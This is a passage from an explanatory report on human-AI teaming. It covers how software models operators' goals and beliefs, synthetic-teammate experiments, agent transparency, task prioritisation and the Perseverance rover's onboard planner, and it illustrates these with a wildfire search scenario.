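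This matters most to what DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) call action-oriented teams, such as military and medical ones, whose members depend heavily on each other and have little time. *Human-AI teams* (Hagemann, Rieth and colleagues, 2023) describes the benefit as a shift from explicit to implicit coordination. For example, a robot sees that a person has reached a certain point in an experiment and prepares the materials for the next step. A robot with a wrong model of the person would prepare the wrong materials. Hagemann and colleagues therefore also want machines to detect when collaboration is breaking down and return to explicit messages.

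### How software can represent a person

People form mental models of their colleagues automatically, but engineers have to give a machine some equivalent. Lindley and colleagues note that explanations from AI systems are often one-sided, because they help the person learn about the system while the system has no model of the person. They say an agent "understands" its team when it maintains certain representations and acts in ways that fit the team's situation, a definition that makes no claim about experience.

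One approach is to make the representation explicit. In 2017, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues presented a framework that records each team member's goals, roles, capabilities and beliefs as logical statements. They applied it to a simulated space station repair, where two robots kept models of each other and of a human worker and used them to coordinate.

The software also has to update its record from what it observes. Goals are hard to observe directly, so it can treat them as hypotheses and use Bayes' rule, which revises a probability using new evidence. Suppose the software starts with even odds on whether the operator is tracking the fire or looking for walkers. It estimates from past missions that an operator tracking the fire opens the bridge camera in 60% of minutes, and one looking for walkers in 20%. If the operator opens the bridge camera, the probability that the operator is tracking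 the fire rises to (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 75%. If the operator opens it again in the next minute, and the two events are independent given the goal, the probability rises to 90%.

The arithmetic is easy, but it depends on good estimates of how people behave, which are hard to get. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2021 demonstration by Seo and colleagues, who used Bayesian inference to detect mismatches between team members' mental models in simulated healthcare. Seo's team specified in advance how the task worked and how each member would act, but a search operator facing an unfamiliar fire has no such specification.

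### Inferring what a person has seen

A person's beliefs about where things are can be easier to infer than their goals, because such beliefs depend largely on what the person has had the chance to see. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) built a robot system that estimates these beliefs while following a person around a house. The system represents a belief state as a list of objects, each with a type and a location, which corresponds to perception in Endsley's model.

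The robot keeps two of these lists, one for its own picture of the house and one for what it estimates the person believes. Both start as copies of the same map. The system then repeats the following steps:

1. The robot's camera and depth sensor detect objects and measure where they are.
2. The software matches each detected object to a remembered object of the same type, choosing the matches that make the total distance moved as small as possible. A cup that has moved from the table to the sink therefore remains the same cup in the robot's list.
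3. When the person comes into view, the software estimates where they are looking from the direction of their hips and shoulders, since head direction is unreliable at that range.
4. If the person has been out of sight, a path-finding algorithm fills in a likely route since the last sighting.
5. At each point on the route, the software works out which objects in the robot's own list would have been within the person's field of view, with no wall in the way. It then updates those objects in the person's list.

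If an object moves behind the person's back, its position changes in the robot's list but not in the person's. The robot might usefully tell the person about the differences between the lists.

Kolb and colleagues measured error as the average distance between each object's location in the inferred beliefs and its location in the person's actual beliefs. If the two sets of beliefs agree on three objects and differ by one metre on a fourth, the error is 0.25 metres. They treated objects of the same type as interchangeable, because it rarely matters which spoon is in the drawer.

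The system was tested in a simulated house, where a person leaves everything tidy, returns to find most objects moved, and walks through for about a minute with the robot following. The robot's inferences about the person's beliefs had an average error of 0.36 metres, well below the error in the person's own beliefs about the house. More than a third of the robot's error came from the simulator, which did not report exactly where the cameras were pointing. Giving the robot perfect information about objects, body positions and routes made almost no difference to its error.

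That last result suggests that the cameras and detection software worked well, but it also shows that the system barely needed its route-guessing step in this test. When Kolb and colleagues removed that step, the error was 0.35 metres. The robot was trailing the person, so it probably had few gaps between sightings to fill. A drone that glimpses a firefighter once every ten minutes would depend on this step much more.

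The researchers then had the robot use a language model to choose which misplaced objects to mention when the person wanted to cook, clean or do one of seven other activities. When the model reasoned about each object separately, 77% of its choices were relevant, but it found only 41% of the relevant objects. When it considered the whole list together, only 56% of its choices were relevant, but it found 86% of the relevant objects. Kolb and colleagues prefer the first method because people at home would rather miss a tip than receive a useless one. A search operator might prefer the second, because someone could die if the robot failed to mention a blocked path.

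The biggest limitation is that the simulated person noticed everything in view and interpreted it by the same rules as the robot. Real people can look straight at things without noticing them. Kolb and colleagues ran the system on a physical robot too, but they did not compare its inferences with what a real person believed. They note that nobody has yet collected a suitable set of people's answers about their awareness in a realistic home or workplace.

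In the valley, the same method could use the operator's screen, instead of walls and sightlines, to judge what the operator has seen. It would update the list of the operator's beliefs only from camera feeds the operator had opened, so the list would be wrong whenever the operator learned something over the radio.

### Is a team's knowledge in its members or in their messages?

All of this assumes that teams coordinate well because of what each member knows. In *Interactive team cognition* (2013), Nancy Cooke, Jamie Gorman and their colleagues reject that as the main explanation. They argue that team cognition is an activity that exists in the interaction between members. They conclude that researchers should measure it at the team level and that it can't be separated from its context. Like Stanton and Salmon's account of distributed awareness, the theory focuses on exchanges, but it treats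 communication itself as the team's thinking.

The disagreement affects what a researcher measures. Under the shared-model account, the researcher tests each member's knowledge and compares the results, while the interactive account calls for a record of who told whom what, and when.

Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, describe one way to score a team's coordination. Three people operate a single simulated drone that photographs targets. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target (I), the pilot and photographer negotiate height and speed (N), and the photographer reports whether the picture is good (F). The coordination score for a target is (F − I) ÷ (F − N), where each letter stands for the time of that exchange. If the three exchanges happen at minutes 10, 12 and 14, the score is 4 ÷ 2, or 2. If the pilot and photographer negotiate at minute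 9, before the navigator's information arrives, the score falls to 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. A score below 1 means the first two exchanges happened in the wrong order. Above 1, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better coordination, so the researchers study how the scores change from one target to the next.

Experimenters can measure team situation awareness by disrupting the mission. They introduce a "roadblock", such as an unexpected target or a broken link between two members, then record who notices the change, who tells whom and who acts to overcome it. *Measuring team situation awareness in decentralized command and control environments* (2017) calls this "coordinated awareness of situations by teams". A team does well if the members who need to be involved notice the change and correct it in time, even if the others don't know about it.

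Suppose an experimenter in the valley blocks the lower path with a fallen tree. One aircraft's camera records it, and the aircraft's software alerts the operator, who warns the crew leader. The crew leader then takes another route. A questionnaire could show that the operator knew about the tree, but the roadblock measure would also show whether the warning reached the crew before they set off.

The measure has practical problems. In an earlier experiment by Cooke and colleagues, teams communicated by text chat and mostly failed to notice when the experimenters broke a link, probably because people expect delays in chat. The researchers did not report the awareness results. In the same task, a roadblock appears only when a team reaches a certain point in the mission, so faster teams meet more roadblocks, and a count of roadblocks overcome would partly measure speed.

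### A synthetic pilot in a human team

The most influential test of these ideas, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018), used the drone photography task to compare three kinds of team, with ten teams of each kind. The navigator and photographer were always inexperienced people. The pilot was either software, another inexperienced person, or an experimenter who followed a script for giving and requesting information at the right times. Each team flew five missions of up to 40 minutes, with 11 or 12 targets in each.

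The synthetic pilot was a cognitive model, a program designed to imitate the steps of human thinking. It had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and it exchanged typed messages with its teammates, who had to write carefully. Their instructions recommended full sentences giving each target's name, type and speed limits, and warned that the software probably wouldn't recognise "haere" as a misspelling of "H-area".

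Cooke and colleagues give the fullest results in their 2016 report on the experiment.

| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Inexperienced human pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score, out of 1,000 | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score, out of 1,000 | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork, from 1 to 5 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
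| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The synthetic and all-novice teams did not differ significantly in team score, so they are usually said to have performed equally well overall. However, the synthetic teams took longer to get a good photograph once they reached a target, and their scores fell between the first mission and the last, while the experimenter's teams improved. The overall score also slightly overstates how well the synthetic teams did. In four missions, technical faults stopped the synthetic pilot from interacting even when its teammates sent clear messages. The researchers treated those team scores as missing and filled them in with statistical estimates, but an operator on a real mission would count them as failures.

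The synthetic pilot's low score wasn't due to poor flying. It averaged 608 with human teammates, but it had averaged 889 in 120 test runs with simple software agents in the other two roles, which was more than the inexperienced human pilots scored in the experiment. People phrase things unpredictably, send information late and ask questions a simple agent never would.

The synthetic teams most lacked volunteered information. Their members sent fewer updates such as "I am at 2,500 feet now" and more often had to repeat a request. Cooke and colleagues describe this as more pulling than pushing of information. The counts only partly support that description, because the synthetic teams also asked about each other's status less often than the other teams did. In the first mission they made 5.5 such inquiries on average, compared with 14.2 in the all-novice teams. The teams differed more clearly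 in how they changed. By the fifth mission, inquiries had fallen by almost half in the all-novice teams, as if members were learning to anticipate one another, but had hardly changed in the synthetic teams.

On the roadblocks, the experimenter's teams had about four times the odds of success of the all-novice teams and about seven times those of the synthetic teams. The synthetic teams' odds were therefore roughly 40% below the all-novice teams'. That difference wasn't statistically significant either, but ten teams of each kind are too few to rule out a real one. In later experiments, researchers tested this side of teamwork much harder by deliberately making the synthetic pilot fail.

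Supporters of interactive team cognition can point to the experimenter's teams, where two novices did far better with a teammate who communicated well, though they had no more training than the other novices. But the experimenter was also a better pilot, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of communication. Supporters of shared mental models can reply that the synthetic pilot communicated badly because it had no adequate model of what its teammates needed and when. The 2016 report does not include results for the members' knowledge, so it can't show which explanation is better. Both theories lead to much the same advice for designers. The software must send the right fact to the right person at the right time, which requires some record of what each person is doing.

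The software in the experiment is now very old, and a current language model would easily interpret "haere" in context. That removes one of the synthetic pilot's problems, but fluent language doesn't guarantee good coordination. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Shaikh and colleagues, in which language models checked and acknowledged understanding less often than people did in the same dialogues, and tended to presume it already existed.

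### What should the machine show?

An operator who has to ask an aircraft for every fact is in the same position as the synthetic pilot's teammates. Transparency is the extent to which a machine shows what it is doing, why, what it predicts will happen next and its level of confidence. The most widely used account is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues introduced in 2014. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* sets out the model's three levels, which resemble Endsley's levels of awareness. In the valley, an aircraft that is leaving its search area might display the following:

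| Level | What the machine shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current actions and plans | "Flying to the upper valley" |
| 2 | Its reasoning | "Fire is approaching the only path out" |
| 3 | Its projection of what will happen | "Can search for 8 minutes; likely to cover 60% of the area" |

With only the first level, the operator knows where the aircraft is going but can't tell a sensible decision from a fault. Knowing the machine's reasoning lets the operator catch a mistake, for example if the crew leader has just reported a second path. The projection shows whether the plan is worth the battery it will use. The machine can also best show its uncertainty there, since "60%" may be a well-tested estimate or little more than a guess.

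According to the same work, operators performed better across several simulation studies as agents became more transparent. But reading the extra information could take operators more time and effort. Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested this in a 2016 experiment in which people directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and a backup. In three of every eight missions, its first choice was wrong because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent. People made better decisions and trusted the agent more when it showed more of its reasoning and projections. Neither workload nor response time increased, although earlier studies had found that both did.

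More explanation can also make decisions worse. In another 2016 experiment, Julia Wright and colleagues asked people to guide a convoy with help from a route-planning agent that was right about two-thirds of the time. Those who saw the agent's reasoning were better at rejecting its bad suggestions than those who saw none. A third group, which saw still more detail, performed worse and accepted bad suggestions more often. Operators may stop checking an agent's suggestions when they have too much information to review.

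The two experiments don't contradict each other, because they added different information to different tasks. They show that transparency can't be judged by quantity alone. A useful explanation contains the fact that would change the operator's decision. In Mercado's experiment, the people had information that the agent lacked, so seeing its reasons helped them spot what it had missed.

Scali and Macredie, in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, argue that any fixed display will fail once a mission becomes fast or complicated enough. In their example, a human pilot works with a software navigator that receives new points to visit. While there are few points, the navigator can show each one's exact position and the order of visits. When there are too many to follow, it could switch to a map of their density and show the exact position of only the next one. The pilot would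 have to practise with both maps beforehand, and the navigator would have to announce the change clearly. Scali and Macredie proposed this as a hypothesis and had not tested it. A density map might also hide an important point.

### Information about the human

This kind of transparency runs only from the machine to the person. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* argues that it must run both ways as agents turn from tools into teammates. Designers have mostly not acted on this, judging by their requirements, the formal statements of what a system must do.

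Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, collected 361 requirements for human-robot teams from 14 sources, including standards from NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration. Of these, 35 were about making the robot's status visible to the person, seven times as many as the 5 about making the person's status visible to the robot. A second collection, of 448 requirements from 19 other sources, had 40 of the first kind and 14 of the second, a ratio of nearly three to one.

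In the second collection, the gap is widest in emergency response and defence, where missions are most like the valley search. None of its 14 requirements about the person's status came from sources on those fields. They came from aviation, healthcare, manufacturing and social robots. Mavridou and colleagues drew on only four documents for emergency response and two for defence, so the absence may reflect those documents more than the fields themselves. Both collections did have a separate category for monitoring human performance, such as detecting fatigue, but it held only 9 requirements in the first and 15 in the second.

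The count doesn't prove that robots need as much information about people as people need about robots. An operator with the authority to intervene has a stronger claim to know the machine's state. Even so, the five specialists whom Mavridou and colleagues interviewed saw a gap, and said that robots need to represent people's priorities, condition and behaviour. All five thought monitoring people was essential but difficult, especially monitoring their intentions or understanding.

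The operator can easily supply some of the missing information by stating it. One requirement in the first collection is that users be able to enter "informal priorities and changes in those priorities". If the operator types that the upper valley now matters most, the software doesn't have to infer it from which cameras the operator opens.

### Teammate or tool?

A machine that keeps a model of its operator and provides information without being asked does some of what a good colleague does. People still disagree about whether to call it a teammate.

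Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) favour the term in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, arguing that people who see AI as a fixed tool fail to use its ability to adapt and contribute to decisions. Hagemann and colleagues likewise start from what good human teams do. They want machines that watch for teammates' mistakes, help without being asked and request help when they can't continue alone. A designer who thinks only of tools may leave these abilities out, because nobody expects them of a simple tool.

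Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) are more cautious in *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*. They call AI agents "designed systems" that, unlike people, cannot choose their own higher goals, and they do not regard them as people's peers. An agent may also serve goals of its designers that the team doesn't share, such as profit. Gupta and colleagues accept that their assumption about goals may not hold in future. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the metaphor itself. He argues that it encourages designers to imitate people instead of building powerful tools that people control, and that it obscures who is responsible.

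Gupta and colleagues report that other researchers accept a machine as a legitimate team member only if it and the people depend on each other in both process and outcome. An aircraft in the valley easily meets the condition on process. The condition on outcome is harder to meet because, although engineers can score the software on the team's result, the aircraft has no stake in whether a walker is rescued or dies.

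Telling people that a teammate is a machine can change how they behave, even when nothing else differs. In an earlier experiment, Cooke and colleagues gave each of 20 drone teams a human pilot they couldn't see, and told half the teams that the pilot was synthetic. The two groups scored almost the same, at 256 and 259. People who thought the pilot was a machine gave it more suggestions, which the researchers interpreted as a greater need for control. They also liked the pilot more and, in the later missions, reported less workload.

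Thinking of the aircraft as a teammate helps an engineer decide what it should report and when, but treating it as a tool keeps responsibility with people, where it belongs. Even Lou and colleagues accept that an AI system cannot be entirely responsible for its decisions. If an aircraft marks a gully as empty and a walker is later found there, investigators will question the operator, the manufacturer and whoever approved the search plan.

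## How does an autonomous system set priorities and allocate resources?

Task management means starting, monitoring, prioritising, carrying out and ending several tasks that compete for attention. An operator does much of this by judgement, but an aircraft's software can compare only the tasks that somebody has described to it in numbers. Tasks on board compete mainly for flying time and energy.

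### From a list of tasks to a plan

Planning software starts from a description of each task. In the spacecraft software described in *Tractable Goal Selection with Oversubscribed Resources* (Rabideau, Chien and McLaren, 2009), each goal has a priority, a start and end time, and a list of its effects on shared resources. For example, writing an image to disk uses space, and deleting one frees space.

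Suppose the operator has entered four tasks, and one aircraft in the valley has 30 usable minutes, including flying time to each place.

| Task | Value | Minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm a heat signature | 10 | 12 | 0.83 |
| Map the fire edge | 6 | 15 | 0.40 |
| Search a ridge | 5 | 8 | 0.63 |
| Relay radio messages | 4 | 10 | 0.40 |

A task can also have a deadline. If the crews need the map within 20 minutes, the aircraft can't confirm the heat signature first, because it would finish the map at minute 27. It could still do both by mapping first.

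A plan is feasible if every task meets its time limits and no resource runs out. Many planners check this with timelines, which are forecasts of how a quantity such as battery charge will change over the mission. The software adds a task to the timeline and rejects any start time that would take the forecast past a limit. During flight, the software compares the forecast with what happens and replans if they differ too much.

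### Strict order or greatest value?

The four tasks need 45 minutes between them, so the aircraft has to leave something out. There are two common rules for choosing what.

Under strict priority, the software never drops a task to make room for less important ones, however many there are. It schedules the heat signature and then the fire edge, which together take 27 minutes. Neither of the other two tasks fits into the remaining three minutes, so the plan scores 16. If the software instead maximises total value, it drops the fire edge and does the other three tasks, which take exactly 30 minutes and score 19.

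The right plan depends on what the operator meant by priority. If a fire crew could be trapped without the map, no amount of ridge searching makes up for not having it, and the strict order is right. If the operator only meant that the map was slightly more useful than searching the ridge, the strict order wastes three minutes and leaves two useful tasks undone.

Rabideau and colleagues point out that strict priority also maximises total value if each task is worth more than all the lower-priority tasks combined. If the four tasks have values of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the plan with the heat signature and the fire edge scores 12, and the other plan scores 11. The choice therefore depends on how much more the map matters than the ridge. An operator who enters 6 for the map and 5 for the ridge search makes the map worth 1.2 times as much, but may not have intended such an exact ratio.

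That is a good reason to let people rank tasks instead of giving each one a numerical value. Strict priority is also easier to predict. Rabideau and colleagues drew on experience with Earth Observing One, a NASA satellite, to develop their method, and found that its scientists were most comfortable with a simple priority scheme. The method is also fast because the algorithm goes down the list once, keeping each goal that doesn't conflict with a more important one already chosen. Checking every combination would mean 16 possibilities for four tasks and more than a million for 20. But the speed depends on fixed start times, which suit a satellite, whose orbit determines when it passes over a volcano, better than an aircraft that can visit the ridge at any time.

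Maximising value makes more sense when a resource is scarce and can't be replaced. In *Utility-Driven Approach to Onboard Scheduling and Execution for an Autonomous Europa Lander*, Russino, Wang and colleagues describe planning software for a proposed lander on Jupiter's moon Europa. The lander's battery can't be recharged. The software builds partial plans and extends the most promising ones first. It scores each by the value already in the plan plus the next step's value per unit of energy. It treats "sample, analyse, communicate" as a single block because data that never reach Earth are worth almost nothing. Likewise, in the valley, confirming a walker is useful only once the operator is told.

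In its more complex test mission, the lander software uses both rules by scheduling batches of tasks in order of priority and maximising value within each batch. A search operator could do the same by putting any task that protects a life in the first batch and letting the software trade off the remaining tasks against each other.

### When the wind changes

Now suppose a headwind cuts the aircraft's usable time to 22 minutes. The best plan is the heat signature and the ridge, which takes 20 minutes and scores 15. Swapping the ridge for the radio relay would fill all 22 minutes but score only 14. Strict priority now gives the same answer, because the map no longer fits after the heat signature and the software moves on to the next task that does. (A stricter version would stop at the first task that didn't fit and score 10, so the operator needs to know which version the software uses.)

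The outcome also depends on when the software receives the wind information. If it arrives at minute 17, an aircraft following the original strict order is five minutes into the map and can't finish it. An aircraft following the best-value plan is five minutes into the ridge if it went there second, and finishes with two minutes to spare. If it had relayed radio messages second, it would have finished that task but had no time for the ridge. Doing the tasks with the highest value per minute first gives up little and offers some protection if conditions worsen.

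A failed task doesn't always require a full replan. Russino and colleagues compare four ways of dealing with a failure, and an invented example illustrates their reasoning. A plan has 20 tasks, each using 5 of the 100 available units of energy, and one task in ten fails.

- If the first failure ends the plan, the machine completes about eight tasks on average and uses only 40 units productively.
- If it waits for people to fix each failure, at 10 units a time, it loses 20 units and has 80 for useful work.
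- If it can fix half of the failures itself by waiting briefly or trying again, at almost no cost, the figure rises to 90.
- If it can also fix another three in ten by replanning, at 2 units each, the figure reaches about 95.

With these numbers, simple retry helps more than replanning. The balance would shift if people were harder to reach, as they would be on Europa, where a lander would be out of contact for more than 42 of every 84 hours. Replanning also lets the machine take advantage of unexpected opportunities, such as a sampling site that turns out to be more interesting than expected, a benefit not included in the list. The model overstates what people can do, because it assumes that they can fix any failure the machine can't.

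### The planner on the Perseverance rover

NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, provides an unusually well-documented example of this kind of software in daily use. At first, its operators sent it a master sequence that fixed when each activity began, when the heaters ran and when the rover slept. They couldn't know how long anything would take or how cold it would be, so they planned conservatively. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a study of the earlier Curiosity rover in which activities took, on average, 28% less time than planned. When activities finished early, the rover sat idle or kept a motor warm for a drive that wasn't due yet.

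On 5 October 2023, the On Board Planner took over the timing. Energy is its main concern. Simply being awake uses more power than the rover's generator supplies, so the rover naps through the day to recharge its battery. Its motors and instruments also have to be warm before use, which takes longer in the cold of the morning. The process works as follows:

1. Operators send a file of activities, with the times at which each may run, the resources it needs and any activities it depends on. They also set limits, such as a minimum battery charge.
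2. The software takes the activities in order of priority. For each, it starts with the permitted times and removes those that would break a limit or clash with something already in the schedule.
3. It places the activity in one of the remaining slots, adds the necessary heating and waking, and moves on. It doesn't look ahead or go back to change an earlier choice.
4. A second program carries out the schedule. If the rover is idle, this program can start the next activity early, and if an activity isn't ready, it can delay it.
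5. A larger deviation, such as a failed activity or one that ends much too early, triggers a new schedule.

Because step 3 doesn't look ahead, it can leave out a task that would have fitted. Suppose the valley aircraft can relay radio messages only during the first 12 minutes, while the heat signature is more important but can wait. A planner that puts the more important task in the earliest gap gives those 12 minutes to the heat signature and has no room left for the relay. It could have fitted in both by scheduling the relay first. The rover's engineers accepted this weakness because its processor runs at 133 MHz and shares its time among about 90 software tasks. A scheduling cycle took six seconds on average in the first year, according to Gaines (2025), in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*.

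Operators can compensate because they can find out in advance what the software is likely to do. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) describes tools on Earth that predict how the rover will treat a plan by using the same core algorithm. Operators can also mark an activity as optional, so that it runs only if there is time and energy to spare. This identifies what they are prepared to lose much more clearly than a numerical priority would.

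The planner's authority is narrow. It can't change when the rover communicates with Earth, and it starts command sequences that people have written rather than driving the motors itself. The safeguards that protect the rover from human mistakes also apply to the planner. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) explains that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) extended this authority in stages. The first release could stretch, shrink and shift activities but had to keep them in order. The second could reorder them within limits and add optional ones. More than 150 staff took part in the training, and the team told its scientists that they still controlled what the rover did and when it was allowed to do it.

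*Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the first year the rover's planner saved about 10% of the energy its generator produced, mostly by cutting heating and idle time awake. The planner also added nearly 800 metres of driving in total, and as much as 75 metres to a single drive, because drives could start as soon as earlier work was finished.

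The planner helped most when something went wrong. Twice in October 2023, an attempt to collect a rock sample failed partway through. Each time, the planner cancelled the heating and waking time for the rest of the work, which saved about 1,000 watt-hours, or nearly 40% of the battery's charge. The third attempt succeeded, and the same three-day plan had room for a drive of more than 300 metres. Verma and colleagues estimate that the old method would have needed three more planning cycles to reach the same point.

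About half of the saved energy was never used. The battery was often nearly full, so the rover had to get rid of the surplus, which came to more than twice the energy it spent on driving in that period. The planner had removed much of the caution from the rover's schedule, but the operators' model of the battery was still pessimistic, so they kept asking for less than the rover could do. Of 45 three-day weekend plans, 35 ended with the battery above 90%.

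Later results fit this explanation. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, during which 96% of optional activities ran, adding about 7.7% to the rover's activities. This is a good result, but the high completion rate means the list of optional activities was probably too short.

Before the planner entered service, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* forecast that the planner could cut energy use by up to 20% and the days needed for some science campaigns by 25%. The measured energy saving is a share of the generator's output, so it isn't directly comparable with the energy forecast. Nobody has measured the saving in days, and Verma and colleagues think it is nearly impossible to work out which path the rover would have taken under the old system. All of these figures come from JPL, which built the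 planner, and rest on estimates of what would have happened without it.

The evidence for reliability is more direct. By 25 September 2025, the planner had run 384 plans over 656 Martian days, and no fault had forced the operators to return to the old method. In the first year, they filed five reports of software flaws, two of which involved the loss of an activity. Parjan and Gaines report that testing for the first release found and resolved 57 anomalies.

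### Sharing tasks among several aircraft

Perseverance has only itself to schedule. With several vehicles, the software also has to decide which one does what. Suppose two aircraft are free, there is a gully and a ridge to search, and each aircraft can take one. The flying times in minutes are:

| | To the gully | To the ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Aircraft 2 | 6 | 12 |

A central planner collects these figures and compares the possible assignments. Both aircraft can reach the gully sooner than the ridge, so they can't each take the closer place. Sending Aircraft 1, the nearest to the gully, there and Aircraft 2 to the ridge takes a total of 16 minutes. Swapping the two assignments reduces the total to 11. Computers can solve this kind of problem exactly, even for hundreds of vehicles, as long as each vehicle takes one task. The problem becomes much harder when each vehicle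 has to visit several places in sequence, because the time each task adds then depends on what comes before it.

In an auction, each aircraft works out its own times and sends only a bid. The simplest version auctions one task at a time. If the gully comes up first, Aircraft 1 bids four minutes and wins, and the team ends up with the 16-minute plan. A better version lets the aircraft raise their bids for a task until one gives up. Aircraft 1 would take only one minute longer to go to the ridge instead, so it bids no more than one minute for the gully. Aircraft 2 would take six minutes longer, so it outbids Aircraft 1, and the team arrives at the 11-minute plan without anyone seeing the whole table.

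Auctions are attractive mainly because they need no central computer that could fail and less communication, though they still need some communication. If Aircraft 2 is behind a hill when the bidding starts, it can't take part, and two groups that have lost contact with each other may both send an aircraft to the same gully. In 2009, Han-Lim Choi, Luc Brunet and Jonathan How published a widely used method in which each vehicle bids on a bundle of tasks and exchanges bids with its neighbours until they all agree. It guarantees at least half of the best possible value, provided a task never becomes more valuable to a vehicle because of the others it has taken on. Half is a weak guarantee for a rescue, although actual results are usually much better than the worst case.

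With only four aircraft and a working radio link, central assignment is the obvious choice. It also helps the operator see why each aircraft is going where it is. Auctions suit large groups or unreliable links better, though an aircraft that loses contact altogether usually switches to a fixed behaviour such as flying home.

Battery swaps make each vehicle's schedule depend on the others'. Suppose one technician needs five minutes to change a battery. If all four aircraft take off together and land 40 minutes later, the technician can start on the first at once, but the others wait 5, 10 and 15 minutes. The total wait is 30 minutes, as long as one aircraft's useful flight. Staggering the launches by at least five minutes removes the queue.

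The planner can treat a swap as a task that takes time and restores energy. A central planner can then schedule the technician along with the aircraft. In an auction, an aircraft that is low on energy has to include the flight home, the swap and the flight back in its bid, and it may also have to bid for a slot with the technician. A task that can't stop, such as relaying the fire crews' radio messages, needs two aircraft for a few minutes because the replacement has to arrive before the first aircraft leaves.

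### When the software can change the goals

In goal reasoning, software can change what it is trying to achieve, instead of only deciding how to meet goals that people supply. In 2010, Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and David Aha described a well-known version called goal-driven autonomy, which has four steps. The system detects a discrepancy between what it expected and what it observes, explains the discrepancy, forms a new goal in response and ranks that goal against its existing ones.

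Suppose the aircraft has confirmed the heat signature and has 18 minutes left for the ridge and the radio relay. Its camera then records smoke on a slope where the fire map shows no fire. The fire may have jumped the valley, the wind may have carried smoke across, or the camera may be faulty. If the software concludes that the fire has jumped, it might form the goal of mapping the new fire, which would take 10 minutes.

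The aircraft can't do all three tasks, so the best plan depends on the value of the new goal. If the software gives it a 7, the best plan is to do the ridge and the new fire, for a total of 12, and drop the relay. If it gives the new goal a 3, the original plan is still better, at 9 against 8. Any value above 4 takes the relay away from the fire crews, perhaps just as the fire is getting closer to them. The planning is correct in both cases, so whoever sets the value determines which tasks the aircraft does, and a wrong explanation of the smoke would lead to a bad decision.

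Goal reasoning therefore requires more authority than replanning does. The differences are easiest to see side by side.

| What the software can change | Example |
|---|---|
| When activities start | The first release of Perseverance's planner |
| Their order, and whether optional ones run | The second release |
| The priority of a goal | Earth Observing One, which could detect an eruption in its images and give further pictures of that volcano a higher priority |
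| The goals themselves | The valley aircraft, if it leaves its assigned tasks to map a new fire |

The operator can limit the last kind of authority in advance, for example by allowing the software to create only certain types of goal, capping their value and listing tasks that they can never displace, such as the relay. The software could also ask for consent when there is time. The Europa lander's software has a similar "ground hold", which stops sampling at set points until people on Earth release it, though they can also switch the holds off and let the lander carry on alone. In the valley, waiting for consent uses up battery, so the operator should decide before take-off which new goals are urgent enough to pursue without consent.

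### Planning with language models

Someone has to turn an instruction such as "find the walkers, but don't leave the crews without a radio" into goals that planning software can use. This software commonly takes its goals in PDDL, a formal language that few rescuers know. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested whether language models could do the translation, using goals that video game testers had written in informal English. All six models were right more than 92% of the time, and the best reached 96%.

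An error rate of 4% is tolerable for testing games, but on a mission a wrong translation is dangerous because the planner will produce a valid plan for a goal the operator didn't ask for. The software should at least restate the goal to the operator in plain words before it acts.

Language models can also do the planning themselves. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested them on 360 new problems in eight domains and checked every plan with a separate program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best conventional planner solved 234. GPT-3.5 had solved none and GPT-5 solved 205, so results in this field go out of date quickly.

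"Rovers", the domain closest to this section's subject, was one of the language models' worst. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of its 45 problems, while LAMA, a conventional planner, solved 34. The test also left out much of what makes missions hard. It accepted any valid plan, however long, and its problems had no durations or numerical quantities such as battery charge. The conventional planners ran on a single processor core, but the models needed large clusters of chips, which a search drone cannot carry. Corrêa and colleagues suggest using language models to handle vague instructions and conventional planners to provide guarantees.

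On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove along waypoints created by generative AI instead of the human planners who normally create them (*Perseverance Rover Completes First AI Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026). The two successful drives show that the method can work, but they are far too few to estimate how often it would fail.

### Letting the pilot choose the plan

The software can work out several plans and let the operator choose, instead of asking the operator for exact values. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a cockpit display for this, designed at the German Aerospace Center with help from fighter pilots. The pilot sets the objectives and priorities for a group of drones, and a planner proposes what each drone should do. The pilot can accept a plan, change it or compare it with another.

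In one example, eight drones are about to attack an airfield when an unexpected missile system appears near the runway. The current plan no longer works, so the planner offers two others. The display shows all three side by side. Each has a percentage for expected success and, below it, separate figures for how well the plan meets the objectives and how much risk it carries. Icons turn yellow or red to mark problems, such as with timing or danger to the drones. The pilot can open more details, including which drone would attack which target and when.

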